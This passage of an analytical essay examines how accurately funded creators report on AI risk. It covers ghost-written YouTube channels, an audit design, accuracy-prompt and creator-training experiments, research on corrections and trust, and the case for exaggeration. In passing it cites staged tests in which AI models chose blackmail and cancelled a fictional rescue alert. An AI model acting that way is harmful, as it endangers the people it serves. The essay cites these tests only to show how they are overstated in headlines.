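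Most claims in the videos concerned real events, but the titles were often wildly exaggerated or false. One title claimed that New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was panicking as Hilton closed hotels, but the video described the opposite of panic. The owner of such a channel earns more when more people watch, the host earns a fixed fee for each reading, and neither is paid extra for accuracy.

One host seems to have changed sides to find an audience. "Felmon" attacked Donald Trump on one channel until May 2026, when fewer of its videos were becoming popular. A few weeks later, the same man was attacking Democrats on a pro-Trump channel. Virelox denies any connection with the second channel, so the switch may not have been Chan's decision. Chan later claimed a political motive and described the videos as exposés of "hypocritical socialists", according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost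 creators’* (2026).

The case shows that a company can reach a large audience with cheap, misleading videos, but not how often paying for views has this result. Researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, had grouped the channels because their videos were suspiciously alike. After Tani's report, YouTube closed 20 channels for breaking its spam rules, but the closures don't measure how many of the channels' claims were false. Unlike these hosts, most known AI risk creators write their own material and publish it under their own names. A campaign that paid a fixed price for readings of finished scripts would resemble Virelox much more closely.

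Payment for views may also encourage mass production on TikTok. Science Feedback found AI-generated pictures or video in 24% of the misleading TikTok posts it sampled. It blames such content partly on platform programmes that reward popular posts regardless of quality. But it could not tell which TikTok accounts were earning money, so it could not determine whether paid accounts produced more of these posts than unpaid ones.

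A change in platform pay would provide better evidence. Platforms usually require a minimum audience and amount of activity before they share advertising revenue. If a platform raised its minimum, some creators would lose that revenue while others kept it. Researchers could then use difference-in-differences, comparing the change in errors among creators who lost pay with the change among similar creators who kept it. This would account for lasting differences between the groups, such as education, but not for a news event that affected only one group.

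### An audit of AI risk content

An audit of AI risk content could borrow from both the medical study and Science Feedback's. The auditors would first list creators with known funding from FLI, ControlAI, Frame or donors on Manifund. They would then use keyword searches to add unfunded creators who cover the same subject, including some who think the dangers are exaggerated. Without this comparison group, a high error rate among funded creators might only mean that AI is hard to explain.

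The auditors would draw two samples from three months of posts, one at random and one weighted by views. The first would show how often creators make mistakes, and the second how often audiences encounter them. The auditors should save each title, thumbnail and video on the day it appears, because creators may later delete posts or, as Spartz did, change titles.

Someone other than the raters would list every checkable claim and find its original source. Raters would then mark each claim as accurate, false, missing a qualifier, or presenting a forecast as fact. They would judge emphasis once for the whole video, since it can't be judged from a single sentence. They should also record whether each error makes AI seem more dangerous or less. Hank Green's apparent omission of the word "extinction" would count as an understatement. Raters would not score judgements, such as Coxon's "gambling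 with our lives".

Raters should work from transcripts without names, sponsors or view counts. Two people should score each claim independently, ideally one who is worried about extinction and one who isn't, and a third should settle disagreements. Some raters will recognise famous videos anyway, so the auditors should also report the results with those videos excluded.

To study how output affects accuracy, the auditors should compare the share of claims that are wrong, because a count of errors would penalise anyone who publishes more. They should compare each creator's busy weeks with the same creator's quiet weeks, because comparing fast creators with slow ones could mislead if careful people choose to publish less. Big news, such as Coxon's resignation, can lead to more posts and more mistakes at once, so the comparison should also allow for what other creators did in the same week.

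Auditors could also measure how the accuracy of Frame's first cohort changed during the fellowship, then compare that with the change among members of the second cohort who were already publishing but had not yet joined. The result would reflect the whole fellowship, including its mentors and its rule about subject matter, so it would not isolate the effect of posting more.

Such an audit need not be very large. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong in quiet weeks and 6% in busy ones, as in the earlier invented example, where quiet weeks had four videos and busy weeks had five. Auditors would need about 370 claims from each kind of week to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five claims per video, that is about 75 videos from each. Mistakes tend to cluster by video and creator, so 150 videos from each would be safer. If two raters each spent an hour on every video, the scoring would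 take 600 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost $30,000. That is less than a third of what AI in Context spent on a single video.

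## Experiments with accuracy prompts and creator training

An audit counts errors that have already reached an audience. The cheapest proposal for preventing them is an accuracy prompt, a short message or question that makes people consider whether something is true before they share it. Experiments on prompts have covered more than 33 million social media users, nearly all of whom were sharing other people's content. Trials with creators are far rarer and smaller, and have mostly measured which topics creators cover rather than whether what they say is accurate.

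### Sharing without thinking about truth

Someone who shares a false claim may believe it, may know it is false and not care, or may not have thought about whether it is true. A reminder about accuracy should help mainly in the last case. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* that this case is the most common. According to their inattention theory, people value accuracy, but on social media they are thinking about other things, such as pleasing their followers.

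The first evidence came from 1,015 Americans who saw 36 real headlines, half of them true. Some participants judged whether each headline was accurate, and they accepted true headlines 56 percentage points more often than false ones. Others said whether they would consider sharing each headline. They chose true headlines only 6 points more often than false ones, and whether a headline suited their party had more than three times as much effect as whether it was true. Only 16% of Republicans believed that police had arrested 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests, but 51% would have considered sharing the story. Yet when the researchers asked how important it was to share only accurate news, the most common answer was "extremely important".

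In a later experiment with 710 people, some participants had to judge each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it. Pennycook and colleagues compared them with an unprompted group to estimate why people shared false headlines. They attributed 51% of this sharing to inattention, 33% to mistaken belief and 16% to people sharing headlines they had just judged false. These percentages apply to people scrolling through mostly blatant fabrications. A creator who has spent a week on a script has had plenty of time to consider whether it is true, so mistaken belief probably accounts for a larger share of creators' errors.

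### A prompt experiment in numbers

In the standard experiment, people in the control group see about 24 headlines, half of them true, and rate on a six-point scale how likely they would be to share each one. The prompted group does the same, but first rates the accuracy of a single unrelated headline, supposedly to help with another study. Nobody tells them which headlines are false. The researchers then compare the groups' sharing discernment, which is how likely people say they would be to share true headlines minus how likely they say they would be to share false ones.

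*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) pooled 20 such experiments with 26,863 participants. The table gives average willingness to share on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | True headlines | False headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.396 | 0.341 | 0.055 |
| Prompt | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.095 |

The prompt raised discernment by 0.04, almost entirely because people became less willing to share false headlines. That is an increase of about 72%, which sounds large because people without a prompt barely distinguished true from false. If these scores were actual sharing rates, and people saw equal numbers of true and false headlines, the false ones would fall from 46% to 43% of what they shared. A creator could truthfully report either the 72% increase or the fall from 46% to 43%, but the fall gives a much better idea of what a prompt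 achieves.

The effect seems to come from thinking about accuracy. When Pennycook and colleagues asked people to rate how funny a headline was, those people's later sharing choices did not improve. But *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* (2024) reports that when people state what they intend to share, the wording of the question changes how well they appear to separate true items from false ones.

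### A weaker replication

In a widely reported early experiment, Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020) found that people's discernment about COVID-19 news was 2.8 times as high if they first rated the accuracy of one headline (*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*). Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated the experiment in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, replacing a few outdated headlines, and found no effect among their first 701 participants. They had planned a second round in case the first failed, and after they added 882 people, discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without it.

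Even this smaller effect is uncertain, because Roozenbeek and colleagues did not adjust for having tested the data twice. They also suggested that the prompt may work mainly on the first few headlines and then wear off. The prompt had no significant effect among Republicans, although the difference between the parties could have been due to chance.

Pennycook and Rand examined these doubts in their meta-analysis. In the eight experiments that recorded the order of headlines, the prompt raised discernment by 0.065 over the first four headlines and by 0.045 over the rest, so the effect weakened a little but lasted through a session of 20 to 30 headlines. Party made no significant difference in the more representative samples, though prompts worked less well on Republicans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Prompts had no detectable effect on the third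 of participants who failed most of the attention checks.

All 20 experiments came from Pennycook and Rand's own group. The pair included every relevant study they had run from 2017 to 2020, published or not, so they did not hide failures. But including every study doesn't rule out a weakness common to all of them, such as the reliance on what people say they would share.

### Prompts on Twitter and Facebook

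Pennycook and colleagues tested accuracy prompts on real Twitter posts. They sent private messages to 5,379 users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. Each message asked how accurate the user thought one non-political headline was. They randomized the date of each message, then compared what people posted over the next 24 hours with the posts of users who had not yet received theirs.

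On days when people posted, the message raised the average quality of the news sites they linked to by 4.8%. They started at 0.34 on a scale where Fox News scored 0.39 and the *New York Times* 0.93, so they were still sharing poor sources afterwards. The improvement also appeared only in plain retweets, not when users wrote their own post or added a comment. Pennycook and colleagues expected this, since people who write something have presumably already given it some thought. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the same message on creators, who write most of what they publish.

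Advertisements can deliver prompts to far more people. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin, Pennycook and colleagues, 2024) reports one experiment that researchers at Meta ran on 33 million Facebook users and another that academics ran on 75,763 Twitter users. On Facebook, prompts replaced about three ordinary advertisements per person over three weeks. Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the first prompt reduced the chance of sharing it again within an hour by 2.6%. The researchers detected no effect over the full three weeks.

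On Twitter, the campaign showed people about three prompts a day for 8 to 22 days, using 50 different videos so that viewers would not learn to ignore them. People in the prompted group shared 3.7% fewer low-quality posts. Only about 60% of that group saw any of the prompts, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 6.3%. The effect did not fade during the campaign. A further experiment with 81,290 users who had not recently shared low-quality content found no significant effect, which is unsurprising because they had little such sharing to reduce.

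These reductions are smaller than the 9% or 10% typical of surveys, but many people scroll past an advertisement without reading it. Timing matters more for a creator programme. A single reminder at the start of a fellowship would probably have no effect by the second week, while a reminder with every upload might keep working if its wording varied.

Other messages have done no better at scale. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two Twitter campaigns aimed at 967,640 users. Some users got a video about emotional manipulation that had worked in earlier tests, and others got an unrelated video. The researchers expected the first group to share less from unreliable sources, but they list the paper under "null results". The video taught people to recognise a trick and was not an accuracy prompt, so this result doesn't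 contradict the smaller Twitter campaign. It does show the risk of assuming that a message will change what people post because it did well in a survey.

### When the goal is to gain followers

Most prompt experiments give people no reason to want attention. In *Self-certification*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2024) instead told participants to gain as many followers as possible on a simulated platform. Every post they shared gained them about 100 followers, whether it was true or false.

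In the first of three experiments, 149 people saw 20 posts about the war in Ukraine. Asking people to judge each post's accuracy before deciding whether to share it raised discernment by 5 percentage points, which could easily have been chance in such a small group. Allowing people to share only posts they had marked as true raised it by 17 points. Participants could have lied to get round this rule, but Howe and colleagues found no sign that they did.

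The rule worked less well for posts that people were keen to share. In the second experiment, 400 Democrats and Republicans saw political posts chosen for their appeal, and the same rule raised discernment by only 7 points. Participants believed almost 40% of the false posts, so they could honestly certify them. Accurate fact-checks alone did not significantly improve discernment, because people kept sharing posts they knew were false. Fact-checks and certification together raised discernment by 29 points.

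In the third experiment, with 434 people, the standard prompt of rating one unrelated headline changed discernment by −1 point, give or take about 4. A short training course raised it by 22 points. Combining certification with a warning that most earlier participants had thought a post false raised it by 23. The course had an unfair advantage because it named the three unreliable outlets in the experiment, and every false post came from one of them. A course for AI risk creators could not give them such a reliable clue.

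General reminders seem to do little for people chasing followers, and promising that a post is true helps only if they can tell whether it is. This fits wider evidence that people make more accurate judgements when they are paid for accuracy. People need both a reason to care about accuracy and the information to act on it.

### Asking for reasons

Accuracy prompts can ask people for their reasons as well as a yes-or-no judgement. Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation*, asked 1,668 people whether they would share various headlines. One group only made that decision, and a second also judged each headline's accuracy. A third group also had to write down the reasons for their accuracy judgements, and a fourth did the same and worked through a checklist of reasons.

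Judging accuracy made people less willing to share headlines, especially false ones. Writing reasons cut the sharing of false headlines by a further 27% and of true ones by a further 14%. The checklist then cut both by about the same amount, 17% and 18%, so people shared less but were no more selective.

Whether writing reasons improved discernment depends on the measure. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of someone who shares 20% of true posts and 10% of false ones. If a prompt lowers both rates by 5 percentage points, the difference between them is still 10 points. But if the person sees equal numbers of each, false posts fall from a third of what they share to a quarter. In the experiment, writing reasons did not significantly increase the difference between the two rates, but it did improve their ratio, although people also shared less of what was true.

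Writing reasons made people less willing to share headlines they had at first believed, both true and false. A general reminder probably would not do that. The loss of true posts would matter to a funder who counts output. A creator with a quota can't respond to doubt by publishing less, and may learn to type any plausible reason in ten seconds.

### Training for creators

Training aims to change what creators know. *Influencing the influencers* (Motta, Liu and Yarnell, 2024), the main field experiment, involved 105 mental health creators on TikTok with almost 17 million followers between them. Some received a digital toolkit that summarised research on five themes, such as the link between mental and physical health. Others received the toolkit and an invitation to online training sessions. The researchers coded 3,465 videos from the month before and the month after the intervention.

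In the toolkit group, the share of videos that mentioned at least one of the themes rose from 28% to 31%. In the control group, it fell from a little under a third to 21%. The statistical model estimates the toolkit's effect at 10 percentage points, which is statistically significant, but most of that comes from the fall in the control group. The toolkit group's 3-point rise could have been due to chance. The group with both toolkit and training ended at 26%, lower than it began, and did not differ significantly from the control group.

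Even the 10 points are hard to interpret because of how creators entered the trial. Motta and colleagues first assigned 20 creators at random to a control group and never contacted them. They invited the other 85, and only 42 agreed to take part, of whom 17 received the toolkit alone and 25 received both. The trial therefore compares volunteers with a control group that includes people who would have refused. Motta and colleagues acknowledge that they may have recruited unusually motivated creators and so overstated the effect. Comparing all 85 invited creators with the 20 controls would have avoided this problem, but it would also have diluted any benefit.

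The trial also did not measure accuracy. A video could mention a theme and get it wrong, or be accurate about something else. The researchers excluded any creator who had posted harmful or misleading material in the videos they examined, so the trial can't show whether a toolkit helps those who make the most mistakes. For AI risk, the equivalent result would be creators mentioning control runs more often after reading a guide to them. That would be useful, but someone would still have to check whether what they said was accurate.

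*Influencing the Influencers* (Glauser, 2026) describes a smaller study in which the creator Kenzie Brenna made one video about helping a distressed friend before a training programme and another after it. About 1,000 Americans aged 14 to 22 each watched one of the two, chosen at random. Of those who saw the later video, 80% found it informative, compared with 60% for the earlier one. Brenna may have improved just by making a second video on the same subject, and viewers can find a video informative without knowing whether it is correct.

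Glauser's article also contains a small example of the kind of error such training should prevent. Glauser writes that 26% of the creators who received the toolkit and training invitations referred to the themes, compared with 21% of the control group. Those percentages are shares of videos, not creators, and the article omits that the 26% was a decline. The article is about fighting misinformation, and Glauser had no evident reason to mislead anyone. A reminder to care about accuracy would probably not have caught the mistake, but checking the sentence against the original paper would have.

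Organisations including Harvard's school of public health and the World Health Organization now run programmes for health creators. None of the trials described here gave creators help from a fact-checker and then scored the accuracy of their posts, although fact-checking is the support an AI risk funder could most easily buy.

### Creators who believe the claim

Prompts work by getting people to use knowledge they already have. In Pennycook and Rand's meta-analysis, the less plausible people found a headline, the more a prompt reduced their willingness to share it. They conclude that prompts won't improve the choices of people who believe a false item. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026), a study of Chinese readers, similarly found that people were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had misjudged it as true.

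A general reminder about accuracy is therefore unlikely to help an AI risk creator who has read a paper, written a script and come to believe what it says. If the narrator of the *Species* video sincerely thought that Anthropic's prompts were "totally neutral", he would have confidently told anyone who asked that the video was accurate.

Prompts may still help with the parts of the work that creators do quickly. Posting clips of other people's interviews is close to retweeting, where the Twitter message did have an effect. Prompts might also help with titles, since a creator may research a video for a month and then pick its title in a few minutes while thinking mainly about clicks. Drew Spartz knew that the "attempted murder" he described took place in a staged test, so it would have been more useful to ask him what someone who saw only the title would conclude than whether he believed the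 story.

A prompt can also warn about a known weakness. In *Good news or bad news?* (2025), researchers warned high school students that positive stories were especially likely to be misinformation. The students became much less willing to share false items and slightly less willing to share true ones. A similar prompt for AI risk could warn that alarming results often come from tests with unusual conditions. But a creator who took this too far might play down real dangers, so creators should be asked to state the test conditions, not to adopt a calmer tone.

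### A trial that a fellowship could run

A fellowship could test such a question cheaply. With 14 fellows for ten weeks, like Frame's second cohort, it would produce 420 pieces if each fellow published three a week, as the first cohort did. Before publishing each piece, the fellow would fill in one of two versions of a short form, which software would choose at random. The first version requires only the title and a link to the main source. In the second, the fellow must also paste in the passage that supports the title and name the condition on the finding that viewers would most need to know.

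Two raters who don't know which form the fellow saw would compare each title and main claim with the source. At ten minutes per piece for each rater, that would take 140 hours and cost $7,000 at $50 an hour. If 20% of pieces with the plain form misstated the finding or left out an important qualifier, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%. It could not detect the much smaller effect of a typical survey prompt, since distinguishing 20% from 18% would require about 6,000 pieces for each version of the form.

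Fellows might carry the habit over to pieces that got the plain form, which would make the question look less useful than it is. This problem would be worse with a toolkit or training session, because fellows couldn't unlearn it between pieces. The fellowship could instead copy the Twitter experiment by giving each fellow the materials in a randomly chosen week, then comparing those who have had them with those still waiting. All of the fellows would already have agreed to take part, so volunteers would not differ from controls as they did on TikTok. But with 14 fellows, the experiment could detect only a very large effect.

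The fellowship should also count finished pieces and ask fellows why they abandoned drafts, since a question that stops false claims may also stop true ones. It should not save money by testing the form on AI models that imitate its fellows. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with AI copies built from their answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, including willingness to share misinformation, the copies' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's.

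## Experiments on corrections, exaggeration and trust

Some errors will get past any form or training session, and the creator then has to decide whether to correct them in public. The decision depends on how much a correction changes what viewers believe and how much it damages the creator's reputation. Experiments on both questions also help to assess the argument that a little exaggeration is justified if it draws attention to a large danger. Almost none of these experiments concern AI, so they are a rough guide to how an audience would treat a creator who gets an AI story wrong.

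### How much a correction repairs

A false claim can keep influencing people's thinking after they learn it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the usual experiment, described in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, participants read 10 to 15 statements about an unfolding event. An early statement suggests a cause, and a later one withdraws it. In a well-known version, the event is a warehouse fire and the early statement implies that someone was careless. People who clearly remember the correction still use the carelessness to explain the fire, even if the researchers warned them about this effect.

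Misinformation usually has only a small effect after it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found an average correlation of −0.05, which would explain 0.25% of the variation in people's answers. Corrections worked better when they came from whoever had made the false claim, and worse after a delay, after the claim had been repeated, or when people had heard it from a credible source. A trusted science educator's mistake is therefore harder to correct than an anonymous account's, but the educator is also the best person to correct it, preferably within days.

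Walter and Murphy report in *How to Unring the Bell* that real-world misinformation is harder to correct than misinformation invented for an experiment, and that political misinformation is harder to correct than medical misinformation. Corrections about AI may become less effective if opinion on AI divides along party lines.

Researchers disagree about whether corrections work against false scientific claims. Chan and Albarracín (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, concluded that, on average, they do not. Their corrected estimate of the effect was 0.11 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that this figure mixed two different quantities: how far a correction moves people away from a false claim, and how far corrected people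 remain from those who never heard the claim. Chan and Albarracín had given the second quantity a minus sign before averaging.

Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five more he had wanted to lose, and concluding that the diet had no effect. When Simmons separated the two quantities, corrections had moved people by 0.48 standard deviations and left 0.39 standard deviations of the false claim's effect in place. He advises against citing even these averages, which would mean that corrections undid slightly more than half of the effect, because the studies behind them differ so much.

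In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín say they used "debunking" to mean removing a false belief and never suggested that corrections do nothing. They add that studies in which corrections failed seem to be missing from the published record, so the true benefit may be smaller than it looks. Butler and colleagues thought that 18 of 52 papers citing the original work had misread it as showing that corrections barely work, while Chan and Albarracín counted six. Even six is a fair number of specialists misled by a summary that left out an unusual definition, and a creator who read only that summary would have made the same mistake.

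The best test outside the United States is Porter and Wood's *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021). They randomly assigned people in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom to see fact-checks, testing 22 in all. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, while seeing the false claims had raised them by less than 0.07. One more exposure to a claim evidently does little to change opinions on a familiar controversy. Few viewers have any prior opinion about a laboratory test of AI models, so the first account they hear, right or wrong, may matter much more.

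### Fading and backfire

Porter and Wood could still detect most of their effects more than two weeks later, but others have found faster decay. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which the benefit of a fact-check had largely gone within two weeks, though simple reminders made it last longer. In *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions*, Carey, Guess and colleagues found that improvements disappeared within weeks even when people received repeated fact-checks. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an effect can be detectable and still be much smaller than on the first day. A creator who has made a serious mistake should probably mention the correction again in the next video on the subject.

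In *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation*, a correction that referred only vaguely to the false claim and offered no other explanation had no effect. An example would be "Some details in my last video were wrong." A better correction for the *Species* video would tell viewers that the employee was a character in a test, and that the models had cancelled a fictional rescue alert. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness*, found that a correction worked no better when it explained the error as either an honest slip or a deliberate lie, so the creator need not spend long on how the mistake came about.

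In one experiment in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the effects of good and bad news about equally. Bad news had a larger effect to begin with, so some of its influence remained after the correction. If this holds for AI, exaggerated warnings will be harder to undo than exaggerated reassurance.

In only two of the five experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran on students in 2005 and 2006, corrections strengthened a false belief among the people most inclined to hold it. Journalists and other researchers turned this into a general law that facts harden false beliefs, and many people have since heard that corrections make matters worse. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, objects to that reading of his work and reviews later studies in which such effects were extremely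 rare. Porter and Wood saw none in their four countries.

For *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) showed 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa fact-checks of posts about the Paris Olympics, then questioned them again after the Games. Participants were slightly more likely to think that *other* people believed the debunked claims, by an eighth of a standard deviation. Fact-checks that confirmed true statements had much larger and more durable effects, of 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations. This gives creators some reason to spend most of a correction on what did happen.

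### Being corrected by a stranger

Corrections might also teach the person who made the error. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, tested this on 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories. The researchers built automated accounts that looked human, each at least three months old with 1,000 or more followers. When a user posted one of the stories, an account replied that the story might not be true and linked to a Snopes fact-check.

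Over the next 24 hours, the corrected users retweeted slightly worse material. The accuracy of the news sources they chose fell by about 1%, their partisan slant rose by a little over 1%, and the language became about 3% more toxic. The tweets they wrote themselves did not get worse. MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* said that corrected users "post even more misinformation", which is a stronger claim than the finding that the average quality of their sources dropped slightly.

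David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks that a public correction makes people think about embarrassment instead of accuracy. People give little thought to a retweet, so a distraction does more damage there. A correction from someone of the same party had a slightly larger bad effect, which counts against the simpler explanation that people were lashing out at opponents. Rand's explanation would also explain why the private accuracy messages that Pennycook and colleagues sent to Twitter users had improved what they retweeted.

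Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) detected no overall change in what people on X posted after a public note corrected them. For AI risk creators, who mostly publish their own material, a stranger's correction will therefore most likely make their later work no better or worse. Someone who wants a creator to improve would do better to write to them privately first, but the audience still needs a public correction because viewers won't see the private message.

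### What an admission costs

In *The Corrections Dilemma*, Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) measured what a news outlet gains and loses by retracting a story. They showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. CBC had in fact covered the man and later retracted its story. Participants then saw a second feed with a retraction from CBC, a critic's tweet asking why CBC had trusted such an unreliable source, both, or neither. The table compares each of the other groups with people who saw neither, on four-point scales.

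| Second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Critic's tweet | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction and critic, CBC named first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Critic and retraction, critic named first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction cut the share of people who believed the story from 63% to 19%, and it reduced trust by about an eighth as much as it improved accuracy. The comparison with the critic is a little unfair, because CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short, while the critic only raised a question. But it is realistic, since outsiders can rarely prove that a story is false.

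Among people who had already seen the critic's tweet, CBC's own admission lowered trust by another 0.08 points and raised accuracy by another 0.41. Silence would have preserved a little trust but left most readers misinformed. Dan Gillmor, one of the researchers, argued in Nieman Lab that news organisations should accept the short-term loss. A sensible audience should also lose some trust in an outlet after learning of a serious mistake.

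Only people who see a retraction benefit from it, and usually few do. Nyhan cites research on the weeks before the 2016 US election, when 3% of those who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy site also read the fact-check. Suppose a million people watch a false video and 63% believe it, as in the CBC experiment. A retraction as effective as CBC's would change the minds of about 13,000 of those 630,000 believers if it reached 3% of viewers, and about 220,000 if it reached half. The loss of trust would also grow with the retraction's audience, so a creator can look honest while losing almost no trust by posting a correction where hardly anyone will see it.

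Admitting an error can help a reputation in some respects. In *No harm in being self-corrective*, Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) asked Germans to read an interview with an invented psychologist. He either volunteered that an old study of his had weaknesses and was probably not quite right, or insisted that it had none. In the first of two experiments, with 337 participants, the admission made him seem more honest and well-meaning than the denial did, and no less expert. The second experiment suggested that most of the difference came from the denial harming his reputation.

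Romberg's promises about his future work mattered much more. Readers rated the credibility of his future research at about 2.9 out of 6 when he refused to adopt the reforms under discussion in his field, and at about 4.2 when he agreed to adopt them. Agreeing to "some" reforms did as well as agreeing to "many". Those readers could not check whether he kept his word. The researchers also excluded 105 people who had misunderstood what he said, so the results describe attentive readers and may not apply to the many people who only half-listen to videos.

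Altenmüller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that is closer to a creator's situation. A science blogger admitted to overgeneralising a study's results, and readers then thought the blogger less expert but more honest and better-intentioned. Overgeneralising is probably the most common fault in AI risk content. Admitting it may benefit a creator whose appeal rests on sincerity, but it is riskier for one who appears mainly as an authority.

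Correcting others can also reduce trust. Chilean participants in *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* held more accurate beliefs after reading political fact-checks but trusted the news less, especially when the fact-check contradicted their own side. A creator who tells a worried audience that a popular AI scare is false can expect to lose some trust as well.

### Doubt, advocacy and false alarms

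Creators sometimes drop a qualifier because they fear doubt will make them sound weak. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested that fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only a little, and mostly when they were told in words that the true figure could be higher or lower, rather than given a numerical range. A creator can therefore report a range of blackmail rates across models with little risk of losing trust. An estimate of the chance of extinction involves a different kind of uncertainty, because it is a judgement about the future and not something anyone can measure.

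Taking a side does not necessarily reduce credibility either. In *Does engagement in advocacy hurt the credibility of scientists?* (2017), Kotcher, Myers and colleagues showed Americans one of six statements by an invented climate scientist, ranging from plain information to support for a particular policy. His credibility was about equally high for five of the six, including a call to limit carbon dioxide from power plants. It dropped only when he called for more nuclear plants. Audiences apparently judge the policy as well as the act of advocating, so demanding a ban on superintelligent AI might hurt a creator's credibility more than demanding safety tests. All six statements took the science as given, and the experiment did not test how overstating it affects credibility.

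Research on weather forecasts comes closer to testing the effects of overstated warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads. A computer advised them, sometimes recommending salt when no frost came. People made worse decisions when false alarms were very common, but a small reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Telling them the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

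This is stronger evidence for giving honest probabilities than for fearing an occasional false alarm. Participants learned the next "morning" whether the advice had been right, and they had many nights to adjust. Audiences can likewise find out within months whether a creator was right that the next model would escape its developers. A warning of extinction at an unspecified date can't visibly fail, so audiences can't learn in this way how much to discount it.

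Experiments on AI warnings have mostly tested whether the warnings persuade people. For example, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms such as bias. This is evidence against the common complaint that such warnings distract people from present harms. It doesn't show whether readers would trust a source again after learning that its headline had exaggerated, and no published experiment found so far has measured this for AI.

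### The argument for exaggerating

Few advocates defend exaggeration openly. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider came close in 1989, when he told *Discover* magazine that scientists who want public support have to offer scary scenarios and say little about their doubts, and that each must find a balance between being effective and being honest. He added, "I hope that means being both." His critics have often quoted him without that sentence. Spelled out for AI, the argument he was wrestling with goes like this:

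1. People have attention for very few warnings.
2. An exaggerated warning gets more attention than an accurate one.
3. The danger is so large that attention to it is extremely valuable.
4. The extra attention is therefore worth more than the harm done by the error.

Attention is certainly scarce, as ControlAI found with its own channel, and a video can't persuade people who never see it.

The evidence that exaggeration wins attention is much weaker. The best example, Spartz's "murder" title, rests on his account of one video. The small advantage of negative words doesn't depend on falsehood, and an accurate title can also be surprising and alarming, such as "Most leading AI models chose blackmail in a staged test". Showing that exaggeration works better would require cases in which the false version draws a bigger audience than the *best* accurate version, and creators who test titles rarely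 put that much work into the accurate one.

If the danger is enormous, attention is more valuable, but so is trust, because people will need to believe later warnings too. The size of the danger therefore doesn't settle whether attention or trust matters more. It does reduce the need to exaggerate, because an accurate account of an enormous danger is already alarming. If someone finds the survey of AI researchers too dull to broadcast, the problem is how they are presenting it.

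Whether the gain exceeds the harm depends on how much trust an exaggeration loses, and the experiments suggest the loss may be small. CBC lost about a tenth of a point of trust for a story that was false at its core. But even very small losses matter if they last. Suppose a creator has fifty more videos to make for an audience of steady size. An exaggerated title that brings in 20% more viewers once will lose more views than it gains if it permanently drives away more than 0.4% of that audience. If about half the audience normally came back for the next video, an experiment would need some 245,000 people in each group to detect a loss that small. Nobody has run one, so the claim that exaggeration always backfires on its source is no better supported than the claim that it benefits the source.

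A creator's exaggeration can also damage trust in everyone who gives similar warnings, while the creator keeps the views. A viewer who learns that the murdered employee never existed may stop believing Rob Miles, or a scientist testifying to a parliament. This is the strongest practical objection to the argument for exaggerating, and it applies even when exaggeration works well for the creator. It also gives funders more reason to care about accuracy than any one creator has, because they support many creators at once.

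Opponents of regulation would need only one famous error, which they could repeat for years. Because of the continued influence effect, people who later heard that the rest of the research was sound might still remember the movement for making up a murder.

### Whether exaggeration is wrong or only unwise

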